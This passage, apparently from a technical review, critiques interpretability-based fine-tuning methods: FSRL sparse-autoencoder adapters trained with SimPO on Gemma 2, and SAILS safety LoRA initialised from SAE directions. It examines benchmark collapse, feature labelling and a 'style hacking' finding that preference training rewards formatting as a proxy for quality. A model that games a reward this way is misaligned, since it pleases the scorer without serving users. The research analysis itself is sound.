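$$z = W_a\,x + b_a$$

A soft threshold then turns each number into a proposed change:

$$v_i = \text{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

If $z_i$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, the change $v_i$ is zero. Otherwise, $v_i$ is $z_i$ moved toward zero by $\tau$. The edited latents are $f' = \text{ReLU}(f + v)$, and the model continues with $x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$, which includes the error add-back described earlier.

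Suppose a latent stands for apologies and the threshold is 0.10. The table follows this latent through four tokens.

| $z_i$ | Proposed change $v_i$ | Latent before | Latent after | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.90 | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| −0.90 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first token, the adapter turns on a latent that was off, which scaling the latent could not do. On the last token, the adapter outputs a large negative number, which has no effect.

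Training minimises the preference loss plus $\alpha \sum_i |v_i|$, an L1 penalty that grows with the size of each proposed change. Because the penalty applies to $v$ rather than to the actual change, a proposal like the one in the last row adds to the loss without having any effect, and training tends to remove it.

FSRL also avoids part of the gradient problem that affects scales. A scale gets no gradient when its latent is off, but an FSRL adapter still gets one wherever it would raise that latent. There is no gradient while $z_i$ is inside the threshold. The weights start between $-10^{-6}$ and $10^{-6}$, and the threshold starts at $10^{-6}$. A residual vector has thousands of coordinates, so most values of $z_i$ probably begin just outside the threshold. The adapter therefore starts by making many tiny changes, and training enlarges some and eliminates the rest.

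### A readable output from a dense rule

The adapter outputs a list of feature changes, but its input is the raw activation. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on the models that Ferrao and colleagues used, lists a residual stream of 2,304 coordinates for the smaller one. The adapter therefore has a row of 2,304 weights for each of the 65,536 latents, or about 151 million weights in all. A reader can see that the adapter raised the apology latent on a certain token, but not whether it did so because the user was angry or because the prompt ended in a question mark, since that depends on a row of unlabeled weights.

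This matters for predicting what the model will do on new text, because a log of past changes covers only the inputs someone has already run.

The translation proposed in the 2024 LessWrong thread would be one way to read the rule. If $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_a$, the number $w_i \cdot d_j$ measures how strongly latent $j$ pushes the adapter to raise latent $i$. There are 4.3 billion such numbers, but a reader interested only in apologies needs 65,536 of them, of which only about 73 matter on any one token. These numbers would explain the rule only if a few of them accounted for most of the variation in $z_i$, the corresponding latents had accurate labels, and the adapter responded little to the reconstruction error. Training encourages none of this, because the L1 penalty favours short outputs and does not push $W_a$ to be sparse in terms of features.

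An easier approach would be to interpret $v_i$ the way researchers interpret a latent, by collecting passages where the adapter raises latent $i$, asking a language model to describe what they have in common, and testing the description on new passages. Each latent would then have one label for what it represents and another for when the adapter raises it.

Some later methods also use features on the input side. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) computes a map from the features of the prompt to the features that control the response. It trains no steering policy, so its rule is a table of features. By contrast, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a policy that selects features to amplify at each token and logs its choices. The log is easier to read than an FSRL output, but the reasons for the choices remain in the policy's weights.

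### The training setup

Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with two billion (2B) and nine billion (9B) parameters. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Both adapters act at layer 12, which is nearly halfway through the 2B model's 26 layers but less than a third of the way through the 9B model's 42.

The training data is a version of UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with several answers each. Hugging Face lists this version at about 61,800 rows. A reward model called ArmoRM picked the better and worse answer in each pair, so the preferences come from another neural network's scores. Training ran for ten epochs in batches of 32, or roughly 19,000 steps. On a single GH200 machine, each epoch took about 50 minutes and used 52 GB of memory for the 2B model's adapter, compared with 105 minutes and 93 GB for fine-tuning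 the whole model.

Ferrao and colleagues chose the layer for the 2B model using one-epoch trial runs at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. Layer 12 had the lowest loss, 2.94. They also trained a simple classifier at each of these layers to tell chosen from rejected answers by the activation at the last token, and they take its results as independent support for layer 12. That support is very weak, because the classifier's accuracy was 54.75 per cent at layer 12 and 54.00 per cent at layer 6. The validation set had 200 pairs, so if each answer supplied one activation, the difference is three activations out of 400. The trial runs are better evidence, although they used an earlier version of the adapter.

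### A lower loss and a broken model

The adapters did what the objective asked of them, and both models became much worse at nearly everything a user would want.

| | 2B untuned | 2B with FSRL | 9B untuned | 9B with FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss (lower is better) | 6.99 | 2.58 | 6.09 | 2.46 |
| GSM8K, % correct | 53.45 | 7.05 | 75.73 | 0.00 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, % | 8.48 | 0.98 | 34.71 | 0.20 |

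Ferrao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 and the margin $\gamma$ to 5. With these settings, a model that gave both answers in every pair the same average log-probability per token would have a loss of 5.01. Both untuned models had higher losses. If all pairs had the same loss, 2.58 would mean that a typical token of the chosen answer was about 28 per cent more probable than a typical token of the rejected one.

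Full fine-tuning brought the 2B model's loss down to 2.19, so the adapter achieved about 92 per cent of that reduction while acting at one layer. For the 9B model, the adapter's lower loss (2.46, against 2.74 for full fine-tuning) is not a fair comparison, because the fully tuned model is a public checkpoint trained on different data. According to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, the checkpoint was trained on gemma2-ultrafeedback-armorm, whereas the adapter was trained on llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm. The names suggest that a Gemma model wrote the answers in the first dataset and a Llama model wrote those in the second, so only the adapter was tested on the kind of answers it had trained on.

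The GSM8K test set contains 1,319 school maths word problems. The untuned 9B model solved about 1,000 of them, and the adapted model solved none. Some of the problems are very easy, so even a model that reasons badly would usually solve a few. The adapted model may have written text so garbled that the scoring software found no usable answer in it.

The 2B model's sample outputs make this plausible. Asked for actors who started on Broadway, the untuned model writes a normal list with some wrong facts. The adapted model begins "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers" and continues without spaces, mixing in asterisks, stray Korean or Japanese characters and invented names. These faults explain why such answers lose on AlpacaEval, where a win rate of 0.20 per cent means one or two wins in 805 prompts.

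Ferrao and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but their scores for the untuned models are suspect. They report 30.11 per cent for the 2B model and 33.86 for the 9B model, where guessing among four options gives 25. *Gemma 2* reports 52.2 and 71.3 for the pre-trained versions with five worked examples in the prompt, and Google's *Model Page* (2024) reports 51.3 and 71.3. Instruction tuning doesn't explain the gap, since Meng and colleagues measured 72.7 for the same instruction-tuned 9B model. Ordinary differences in prompt format don't explain it either, since Google found a standard deviation of only 2.1 points for the 2B model and 0.9 for the 9B model across 12 combinations of format and scoring.

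Something probably went wrong in the MMLU evaluation, perhaps a missing chat template or start-of-text marker. The untuned scores are so close to chance that MMLU could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge. Ferrao and colleagues call their MMLU results mixed and draw no strong conclusion from them. The GSM8K result doesn't have this weakness. Their untuned 9B score is lower than the 87.4 that Meng and colleagues report, but the fall from 75.73 to zero is large enough to allow for differences in setup.

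### Why the models broke

Ferrao and colleagues give two explanations. One is that SimPO has no KL penalty, a term that keeps the tuned model close to the original. SimPO compares only the two answers in a pair, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose the chosen answer's average log-probability per token drops from −1.0 to −3.0 and the rejected answer's from −0.9 to −3.4. The loss improves from 6.00 to 1.31, even though the typical probability of a token in the chosen answer falls from 0.37 to 0.05. The lost probability shifts to other outputs, which can include text without spaces, because the loss does not depend on which outputs gain it.

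This can't be the full explanation, because Meng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the same 9B model with the same objective, also without a KL penalty, and its scores improved. GSM8K rose from 87.4 to 88.0, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1 to 72.4. They kept the model near the original with a small learning rate. Ferrao and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for their own full fine-tuning run but $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 2B adapter, which is 250 times larger, because they believed the L1 penalty would keep training stable. Learning rates for such different parameters aren't directly comparable, but the L1 penalty limits the size of the changes to the latents, and a small change to the latents can have a large effect on the text.

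The other explanation is entanglement, meaning that the latents that serve the preference objective are also used for other tasks, such as reasoning, and performance on those tasks suffers when the adapter changes them. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* makes this plausible. It reports that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. That experiment involved no preference training, so feature steering alone can cause this kind of damage.

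The design comparisons for the 2B model provide the most informative evidence. Two earlier variants used a different SAE and did not clip the edited latents at zero. One of them also replaced the soft threshold with a ReLU, so it could only increase latents.

| Adapter | L0 of the SAE | Clips edited latents at zero? | Preference loss | L0 of the adapter | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
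| Final version | 73 | yes | 2.58 | 95 | 7.05 |
| Earlier, soft threshold | 21 | no | 2.60 | 360 | 44.05 |
| Earlier, ReLU | 21 | no | 2.71 | 930 | 30.40 |

The earlier soft-threshold adapter, also trained without a KL penalty, reached almost the same preference loss as the final one and kept most of the model's maths ability. An adapter can therefore reach a low preference loss without badly damaging the model, even when it is restricted to SAE features at a single layer. The two adapters score nearly the same on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions (56.17 for the earlier adapter, 56.10 for the final one). The test compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, which may be why it does not detect damage that appears only when the model generates text.

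Ferrao and colleagues conclude that these results validate the final design, because its changes are far sparser. They suggest that keeping latents non-negative matches the conditions under which the SAE was trained and so makes the policy more targeted. A more mechanical explanation is that clipping limits which latents the policy can lower. Without it, lowering an inactive latent still subtracts its decoder direction from the stream, so the policy can raise or lower any of the 65,536 latents. Clipping leaves only the 73 or so active latents that can be lowered, and the L1 penalty removes proposals to lower the others, since they have no effect. An L0 of 95 would then reflect fewer available changes, and would be little evidence of whether the remaining ones are well chosen.

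The maths scores are evidence against Ferrao and colleagues' conclusion. An adapter that makes 360 small changes may disturb a model less than one that makes 95 large ones, although confirming this would require the total size of the edits. Because the SAE and the clipping changed together, the results don't show which of them caused the 37-point drop. Ferrao and colleagues replaced the earlier SAE because it had no labels on Neuronpedia, the public website from which they took their feature descriptions, and not because of its performance. Two further runs, one with the old SAE and clipping and one with the new SAE and no clipping, would separate the two effects.

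### Simpler methods as a baseline

An adapter this large needs to beat simpler ways of steering. Ferrao and colleagues computed fixed vectors from 1,000 preference pairs by averaging the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's activations at the last token, and then added the result at every position. They tried this in the raw residual stream and in the SAE's latents, at five strengths:

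| Strength | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, vector from the residual stream | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.66 | 5.64 |
| Loss, vector from SAE latents | 5.64 | 5.58 | 5.46 | 5.39 | 6.14 |

The best result, 5.39, is far above FSRL's 2.58. At strength zero the model is unchanged, so the loss should be the untuned 6.99, but extrapolating either row to zero gives about 5.7. A tenth of the residual vector is unlikely to lower the loss by 1.30 when twenty times as much lowers it by only 0.05 more. The 6.99 probably comes from a slightly different setup. In that case, FSRL would still be well ahead, but its improvement would be nearer 3.1 than 4.4, and the best fixed vector's would be about 0.3 rather than 1.6.

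Ferrao and colleagues attribute the method's lead over fixed steering vectors to its changes depending on the input. That is probably part of the reason, but the fixed vectors are also simple averages that were not trained to lower the loss. A fairer test would train a single vector of offsets on the same pairs, which amounts to keeping $b_a$ and setting $W_a$ to zero. They argue that any fixed vector, even a trained one, has too little capacity for such varied data, but they report no experiment that tests this.

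They also tested whether the adapter needs a variable number of changes per token. Using the earlier soft-threshold design, they kept only a fixed percentage of the largest changes, from 0.1 to 12.8 per cent of all latents. The best loss was 2.69, at 1.6 per cent, or about 1,050 latents. The learned threshold reached a loss of 2.60 while changing 0.55 per cent, or 360 latents. The loss is only slightly lower, but a reader has about a third as many changes to interpret.

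Ferrao and colleagues also tried a JumpReLU adapter, which penalises the number of changes directly. Its thresholds needed a learning rate about a thousand times higher than the other weights could tolerate. Even with separate learning rates, it did no better than the L1 version in loss or sparsity.

The evaluation lacks an obvious baseline, LoRA. Ferrao and colleagues prove that, near any given input, an FSRL edit is equivalent to a restricted LoRA update, but they don't train a LoRA on the same pairs. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much using the SAE reduces performance. A LoRA confined to layer 12 and trained to a loss of 2.58 would be especially useful. If it preserved the model's maths ability, the SAE features would be the likely cause of the damage. If it also produced text without spaces, the single layer or the training settings would be more likely causes.

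### What the adapter can diagnose

Given these results, FSRL is of no use for producing a better assistant. Ferrao and colleagues recommend it mainly for diagnosis, as a "transparent proxy for observing the alignment process". They reason that an adapter trained on the same pairs with the same objective is subject to the same pressures as an ordinary fine-tuned model, but the adapter's changes are visible.

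If an adapter can lower the loss by raising certain features, then training on the data rewards those features, and an auditor would want to know that before training a real model on it. But many different changes to a model can lower the same loss. Full fine-tuning of the 9B model preserved its maths ability and improved its chat answers, while the adapter severely degraded both. The adapter's list of changes therefore describes a model that behaves quite differently from the fully tuned one. To check how closely the two sets of changes match, one could run the fully tuned and untuned 2B models on the same text, encode both sets of layer-12 activations with the SAE, and see whether the latents that differ are the ones the adapter changes.

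## What the FSRL adapter was found to have learned

Ferrao and colleagues conclude from their adapters that preference training rewards style as a stand-in for quality, a pattern they call "style hacking". They sorted the features into categories, counted how often the adapter changed each category, switched categories off, and retrained without one of them. The counts depend entirely on how the features were labeled. Switching categories off and retraining are interventions, so they show what happens to the model when certain changes are removed, but the labels still determine which changes are removed.

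### Sorting the labels

There were tens of thousands of labels, too many to read by hand, so Ferrao and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to classify them for about 20 dollars. The model gave two yes-or-no answers for each label. The first was whether the feature related to alignment, which covered ethics, honesty, flattery, power-seeking, violence, bias, refusals and planning. The second was whether it related to style, which covered punctuation, capitals, spacing, code formatting, lists, headings, text length and markers of tone. One of the researchers then answered the same questions for random samples of 300 labels, without seeing DeepSeek's answers.

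| Model and category | Both say yes | Only DeepSeek says yes | Only the annotator says yes | Both say no | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 27 | 22 | 24 | 227 | 0.448 |
| 2B, style | 69 | 5 | 25 | 201 | 0.764 |
| 9B, alignment | 27 | 24 | 11 | 238 | 0.548 |
| 9B, style | 23 | 5 | 44 | 228 | 0.461 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It is more informative here than accuracy because most labels belong to neither category. DeepSeek agreed with the annotator on 85 per cent of the 2B alignment labels, but answering "no" every time would have matched 83 per cent.

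For the 2B model, the annotator judged that nearly half of the labels DeepSeek assigned to alignment did not belong there. In the 9B sample, DeepSeek found only 23 of the 67 style labels, so an experiment that switches off "style" in that model probably leaves about two thirds of the style features on. The annotator saw only the labels, so the agreement scores don't measure whether a label describes its latent correctly.

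The categories limit what the analysis can find. Flattery and violence count as alignment, so an adapter that made the model flatter its users would appear to promote alignment. Accuracy and relevance presumably affect which answer is preferred, but they fall into neither category.

### Which features the adapter changes

For each text, Ferrao and colleagues compared each category's share of the SAE's active latents with that category's share under the adapter. The style share rose by 154.8 per cent in the 2B model and 256.5 per cent in the 9B model, while the alignment share fell by 43.5 and 54.2 per cent respectively.

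These figures are relative changes in shares. Suppose 100 latents are active on a token, 20 labelled as style and 20 as alignment. If the adapter changes 100 latents, of which 51 are style and 11 are alignment, the result matches the 2B figures, even though the adapter may not have turned down any alignment latents. Ferrao and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that a lower share doesn't imply suppression.

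A higher share also does not imply amplification. In the first version, the shares described the entries of the adapter's output, which could then only be positive. The final adapter can also lower latents. If the shares still describe its output, they count style latents that the adapter lowers as well as those it raises, so showing that the adapter promotes style also requires the signs of those entries.

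That first version is also an accidental check on the method, because its labels were probably close to random. It reported much smaller shifts, with style up by 2 to 4 per cent and alignment down by 5 to 11, and drew the same conclusion. But its adapter used the earlier, unlabelled SAE, so the labels must have belonged to another one. This was apparently the SAE in the final version, because the annotator's results for the 2B model are identical in both versions. Latents with the same number in two SAEs are normally unrelated. The first version's baseline also fits this explanation, since style labels made up 23.6 per cent of the dictionary and 24 to 25 per cent of active latents, about what random labels would give.

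The small shifts had margins of error below half a percentage point, so they looked reliable even though the labels came from the wrong SAE. The mistake also provides some evidence for the final version. Mismatched labels produced shifts of at most 11 per cent, so a shift of 155 per cent is unlikely to be noise, and the correct labels are probably informative about which latents the adapter uses. The comparison is imperfect because the adapter's design also changed.

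### Switching off style and alignment

The ablation is stronger evidence because it changes the model. Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to all latents in one category, left its other changes in place, and measured the preference loss again.

| Preference loss | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Style changes off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
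| Alignment changes off | 2.63 | 2.67 |

In the 2B model, removing the style changes raised the loss to slightly above 5.01, the loss of a model with no preference between the answers, while removing the alignment changes made little difference. In the 9B model, the style changes accounted for 0.75 of the 3.63 improvement in loss, or about a fifth. About 55 per cent of the 9B adapter's improvement remained when both categories were switched off, so most of it came from changes with neither label. For the 2B adapter, about 35 per cent remained, but that figure would be under a tenth if the untuned loss was nearer 5.7, as the steering-vector baselines suggest.

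The categories differ in size, so Ferrao and colleagues divide each rise in loss by the number of features in the category. If $C$ is a category with $|C|$ features, its loss per feature is

$$\text{LPF}(C) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{without } C} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{|C|}.$$

DeepSeek classified about 15,400 of the 2B model's features as style and 11,100 as alignment. The ratio of the per-feature values, $2.54 / 15{,}400$ to $0.05 / 11{,}100$, is about 36.8. This figure is imprecise because the 0.05 is a difference between two rounded losses. If the true difference is between 0.04 and 0.06, the ratio is between 31 and 46.

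To allow for DeepSeek's mistakes, Ferrao and colleagues also compute what they call a worst case. They assume that wrongly included features contribute nothing and remove them from the count. The annotator accepted 55.1 per cent of the 2B alignment labels and 93.2 per cent of the style labels, so the ratio falls to $36.8 \times 0.551 / 0.932 \approx 21.7$. For the 9B model they report a drop from 4.83 to 3.1, but their losses per feature give a starting ratio of about 5.5, which would make the worst case 3.5 or 3.6.

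Counting every feature in a category is questionable, because the 2B adapter changes only about 95 features on an average token, and thousands of the features counted are ones it rarely or never changes. If the shares in the previous analysis describe the adapter's output, the 2B adapter changes about four style features for each alignment feature, and the 9B adapter changes nearly five. Dividing each category's rise in loss by the number of its features in use gives a style-to-alignment ratio of about 13 for the 2B model and 0.75 for the 9B model. By this measure, a typical style change in the 9B model matters slightly less than a typical alignment change, but the style changes have a larger total effect because there are more of them.

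A control with randomly chosen features would help distinguish the two explanations. For each style latent, one could pick an unrelated latent that the adapter changes equally often and by similar amounts, then switch off the whole random set and measure the loss. If the 2B loss also rose to around 5, the style ablation would show only that removing a large part of a trained adapter breaks it. If the loss rose only to 3, the style label would capture something important. If there are too few heavily used latents outside the style category to build such a set, as may be the case, one could instead switch off small random subsets of style latents that the adapter uses about as much as the alignment latents. The worst-case calculation can't replace this control, because it corrects for wrong labels but not for how much the adapter steers each category.

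### Training again without style

Another weakness of switching off part of a trained adapter is that what remains can be worse than an adapter trained without that part. The adapter's changes developed together, and some may only compensate for others. Ferrao and colleagues therefore also trained new adapters that could not change style latents.

Training the 2B adapter with the style latents masked gave a loss of 3.90, compared with 5.12 when the style changes were removed after training. Nearly half of the apparent dependence on style disappeared once training could find substitutes. Whichever estimate of the untuned loss is right, the masked adapter achieved more than half of the full adapter's improvement, so the style latents help a good deal, but the adapter can improve on the objective without them.

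Masking affected the models differently on other measures. GSM8K fell from 7.05 to 1.97 per cent in the 2B model but rose from 0.00 to 18.57 in the 9B model, still far below the untuned 75.73. TruthfulQA rose from 56.10 to 60.13 in the 2B model but by only 0.8 points in the 9B model, less than the margin of about 1.6 points on a single 2B score. AlpacaEval win rates recovered only partly. If style changes had been the main cause of the damage, masking them should have restored more of the original performance.

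Ferrao and colleagues attribute the opposite GSM8K results to the role that style latents play in the untuned models. On three benchmarks, style latents account for 46 to 53 per cent of the summed values of all active latents in the 2B model, and 16 to 21 per cent in the 9B model. They infer that the smaller model relies centrally on style latents, so masking them forces the adapter to use worse substitutes that derail long calculations. They argue that style latents are auxiliary in the larger model, where masking them removes noise.

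This difference may come mostly from DeepSeek's sorting. It assigned 24 per cent of the 2B model's latents to style, but only 9 per cent of the 9B sample, where it missed most of the latents the annotator labelled as style. In both models, the latents it marked as style have a share of activation about twice their share of latents. The annotator's labels, applied to all latents, might show no structural difference. On TruthfulQA, the untuned 2B model scored 55.75 in Ferrao and colleagues' first version, so there was no loss for masking to undo. This weakens their suggestion that the original adapter lowered the score by relying on features that mix style with truthfulness.

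The sample outputs are more revealing than the scores. With style masked, the 2B model restores most of the missing spaces, and its answer about the names of US states begins "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry of colonial history". Ferrao and colleagues take the livelier tone as a sign that SimPO had found a more compelling way of writing that the formatting damage had hidden. The tone also shows how little the style category captures, since this adapter's most obvious effect on the writing is a change of style even though it could not alter any latent that DeepSeek had labelled as style.

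### The same five features every time

Individual features are harder to reconcile with the style-hacking account. Ferrao and colleagues list the 2B model's five most amplified latents on three prompts, which ask about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. The same five latents appear in the same order each time.

| What the label describes | Broadway actors | State names | 1920s music |
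|---|---|---|---|
| Legal proceedings and evidence | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Start of a document | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Formal mathematical notation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Structure of technical documents | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Punctuation around speech | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

They interpret this as a "formatting mask" that imposes a rigid structure regardless of context. That interpretation relies only on the labels and interprets them too loosely. Under the rules they gave DeepSeek, legal proceedings count as a topic, not as formatting. A question on jazz doesn't call for courtroom vocabulary, and the answers contain none.

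The listed values may have a different explanation. Each value for the music prompt is about 1.4 times the value for the Broadway prompt, so the five latents rise and fall together in nearly fixed proportions. A single steering vector that varied only in strength would produce this pattern, but so could the marker at the start of every text. No tokens come before the marker, so the adapter's output there is identical for all prompts. That output could also be large, because the residual vector at the first position is often unusually large. If the listed values are averages over a text, one large output at the start would yield the same features in the same proportions, with larger values for short texts and smaller values for long ones. The label of the second-ranked latent, "start of a document", fits this explanation well.

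Leaving the first token out of the averages would test the idea in minutes. If the five features then dropped from the top of the list, that would mean the adapter amplified them before the task began, so their labels would have no evident link to the task. The edit could still affect the answer, since later tokens can attend to the first position, but the labels would not help explain how. The masked adapter shows the same pattern with other latents, again in nearly constant proportions. The top one is for statistical and mathematical notation, which looks like a style feature that DeepSeek overlooked.

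### What the style result describes

The claim that training rewards style is about the model's output, but a latent's label describes only what activates it. Cho and colleagues also point out this gap. A latent that activates on colons may mark the point where an explanation begins, so raising it could lead to more explanation. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives an example of how low-level such descriptions can be. When two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed in how often they used tables, a method based on SAE features reported more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". A language model that compared the answers directly reported that the newer version used tables to organise information. Both descriptions were correct, but a classifier given only the SAE-based one would categorise the difference as punctuation.

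A better way to define style features is to vary style and measure which features change. *SteerRM* (2026) does this for reward models. It generates pairs of responses that differ in format or surface style, finds the SAE features associated with format, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. Applying this procedure to the FSRL adapters would replace DeepSeek's interpretation of the labels with a measurement. *SteerRM* also suggests that the style effect may come from the training data. If ArmoRM, which picked the winners in the training pairs, gives higher scores to well-formatted answers, the data contains that preference before SimPO training begins.

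The best evidence that the data does favour style comes from *DSPA*, which also uses UltraFeedback pairs and Gemma 2 models but has no trained adapter and no SimPO objective. It counts how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected answers, and uses the differences to decide which features to suppress. An audit of the features it modifies found that they mainly represent style and text organisation. Unlike FSRL, the method left the models working. The 2B model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, rose from 3.91 to 4.39, and its MMLU score barely changed. Using a fixed set of features for every prompt did much worse, cutting the same model's AlpacaEval score from 17.54 to 9.33. The data therefore does seem to favour style, but the collapse into text without spaces probably has more to do with how the FSRL adapter applies its changes. *DSPA* also relies on SAE features and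 their interpretation, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

The adapter's design may exaggerate the effect. Because of clipping, the adapter can lower only latents that are already active, and in the 2B model about half of all activation is in style latents. Much of what it can lower is therefore style, regardless of the preference data. Training on the same pairs with the winner chosen at random would show how much of the style share comes from the adapter's design. Replacing SimPO with DPO and keeping everything else fixed would show how much comes from the training objective.

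In the first version of their paper, Ferrao and colleagues go further and present the result as a direct explanation of why style affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. A SimPO-trained model from Meng and colleagues had ranked near the top of its size class there. But that model wrote coherent answers, while the 9B adapter lost nearly all its AlpacaEval comparisons, so what the adapter amplified can't be the style that judges reward. The simplest test of the dataset, which requires no SAE, would be to count the headings, bold phrases and list items in the chosen and rejected answers, and check how often the more heavily formatted answer won among pairs of similar length and accuracy.

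## Starting LoRA from sparse autoencoder directions

An FSRL adapter can change the residual stream only along SAE decoder directions. A looser approach uses those directions to initialize an ordinary LoRA, then trains it without that restriction. The trained adapter runs without the SAE, so it can be merged into the weights like any other LoRA and adds no reconstruction error.

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduce SAILS, which applies this idea to safety training, where a model is taught to refuse harmful requests. They argue that LoRA does poorly at this task because the directions for refusal and ethical reasoning are entangled with unrelated concepts, and that an SAE can separate them.

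### From two sets of answers to a matrix

A LoRA adds the vector $BAx$, which is a weighted sum of the columns of $B$, so those columns determine which directions the adapter can write to. SAILS initializes $B$ with directions that are supposed to matter for safety, rather than with zeros.

The method runs the model on safe and unsafe answers, encodes the activations with an SAE, and computes how much each latent's average value differs between the two sets:

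$$\Delta_i = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[f_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[f_i]\,\bigr|$$

It keeps the latents with the largest differences and collects their decoder directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which this collection varies most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for 80 per cent of the variance. A QR decomposition turns the result into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and also provides a basis for everything outside their span. The first $r$ vectors, scaled down, become the starting value of $B$:

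$$B = 0.1 \cdot [u_1, \ldots, u_r], \qquad r = 16$$

Because this $B$ isn't zero, $A$ has to start at zero if the untrained adapter is to leave the model unchanged.

The method has already lost some of the latents' meaning by this point. The absolute value in $\Delta_i$ treats a latent for refusals and a latent for bomb-making alike, as long as each differs between the two sets. Even if every selected latent has a label, a principal component has none, because it mixes many decoder directions.

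Wang and colleagues list a "top feature percentage" of 30 among their settings. If this means 30 per cent of an SAE's 16,384 latents, the method collects about 4,900 directions, while the smaller Gemma model's stream has only 2,304 coordinates. So many directions almost certainly span the whole stream, so only the PCA step narrows the choice. PCA favours directions that many decoder vectors share, whether or not they concern safety, and a random 30 per cent of the latents might produce similar components. Comparing the two sets of components would require no training.

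### The recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues support the design with a theorem. They assume that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions plus noise, and that exactly $r$ concepts differ on average between safe and unsafe answers. The directions of those concepts span the safety subspace $\mathcal{S}$. The recovery error of an estimate $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ is

$$E = \|P_{\hat{\mathcal{S}}} - P_{\mathcal{S}}\|_F,$$

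where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto a subspace and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The theorem compares two methods. One subtracts the average raw activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe answers and returns the line through the difference. Its error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$, however much data it has. The other selects the SAE latents whose averages differ and returns the span of their decoder directions. Its error is at most

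$$\frac{2\sqrt{r}\,\nu}{\sigma_0 - \sqrt{r}\,\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true concept direction, and $\sigma_0$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of true directions, which is low when concepts nearly overlap. A better SAE has a smaller $\nu$, so this bound can shrink towards zero.

The floor of $\sqrt{r-1}$ comes from counting dimensions. If an estimate has $k$ dimensions, then $E^2 = k + r - 2\,\text{tr}(P_{\hat{\mathcal{S}}}P_{\mathcal{S}})$. The difference of averages is a single vector inside $\mathcal{S}$, so $k$ and the trace are both 1, and $E^2 = 1 + r - 2 = r - 1$. This error comes entirely from the $r - 1$ dimensions of $\mathcal{S}$ that a single vector can't span. The SAE method would have at least the same error if it returned only the sum of its directions.

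A method that could return $r$ vectors from raw activations would not have this floor. It could sort the requests into $r$ categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and take the difference of averages within each one. If the theorem's assumption holds within every category, all $r$ differences lie in $\mathcal{S}$, and they span it exactly if they are linearly independent.

Suppose $\mathcal{S}$ is the plane of the first two coordinates, one for refusal and one for sympathy. Safe answers about weapons differ from unsafe ones by $(2, 1, 0)$, and safe answers about self-harm by $(1, 2, 0)$. The overall average, $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, spans only a line, so the error is 1. The two separate vectors span the plane, so they give an error of 0 without an SAE. Real data would be noisier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the SAE to beat using a separate vector for each topic.

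The bound also requires a very accurate SAE. With 16 perpendicular concepts, the bound is below the single vector's error of 3.87 only if $\nu$ is less than about 0.165, which means every decoder direction is within about 9 degrees of the true one. Nobody can check this in a real language model, because the true directions are unknown. The proof also assumes that the method selects exactly the $r$ relevant latents. If it selects 4,900 latents whose directions span the whole residual stream, the error before PCA is $\sqrt{2304 - 16}$, or about 48.

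### Safety scores

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 2,883 general instructions and 11,532 examples from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people try to draw harmful content out of a model and the model resists. A language model, Kimi K2, scored the answers to held-out red-team prompts from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. The capability score was the average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

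| | Safe, 2B | Safe, 9B | Safe, Llama | Capability, 2B | Capability, 9B | Capability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 0.431 | 0.411 | 0.674 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.652 |
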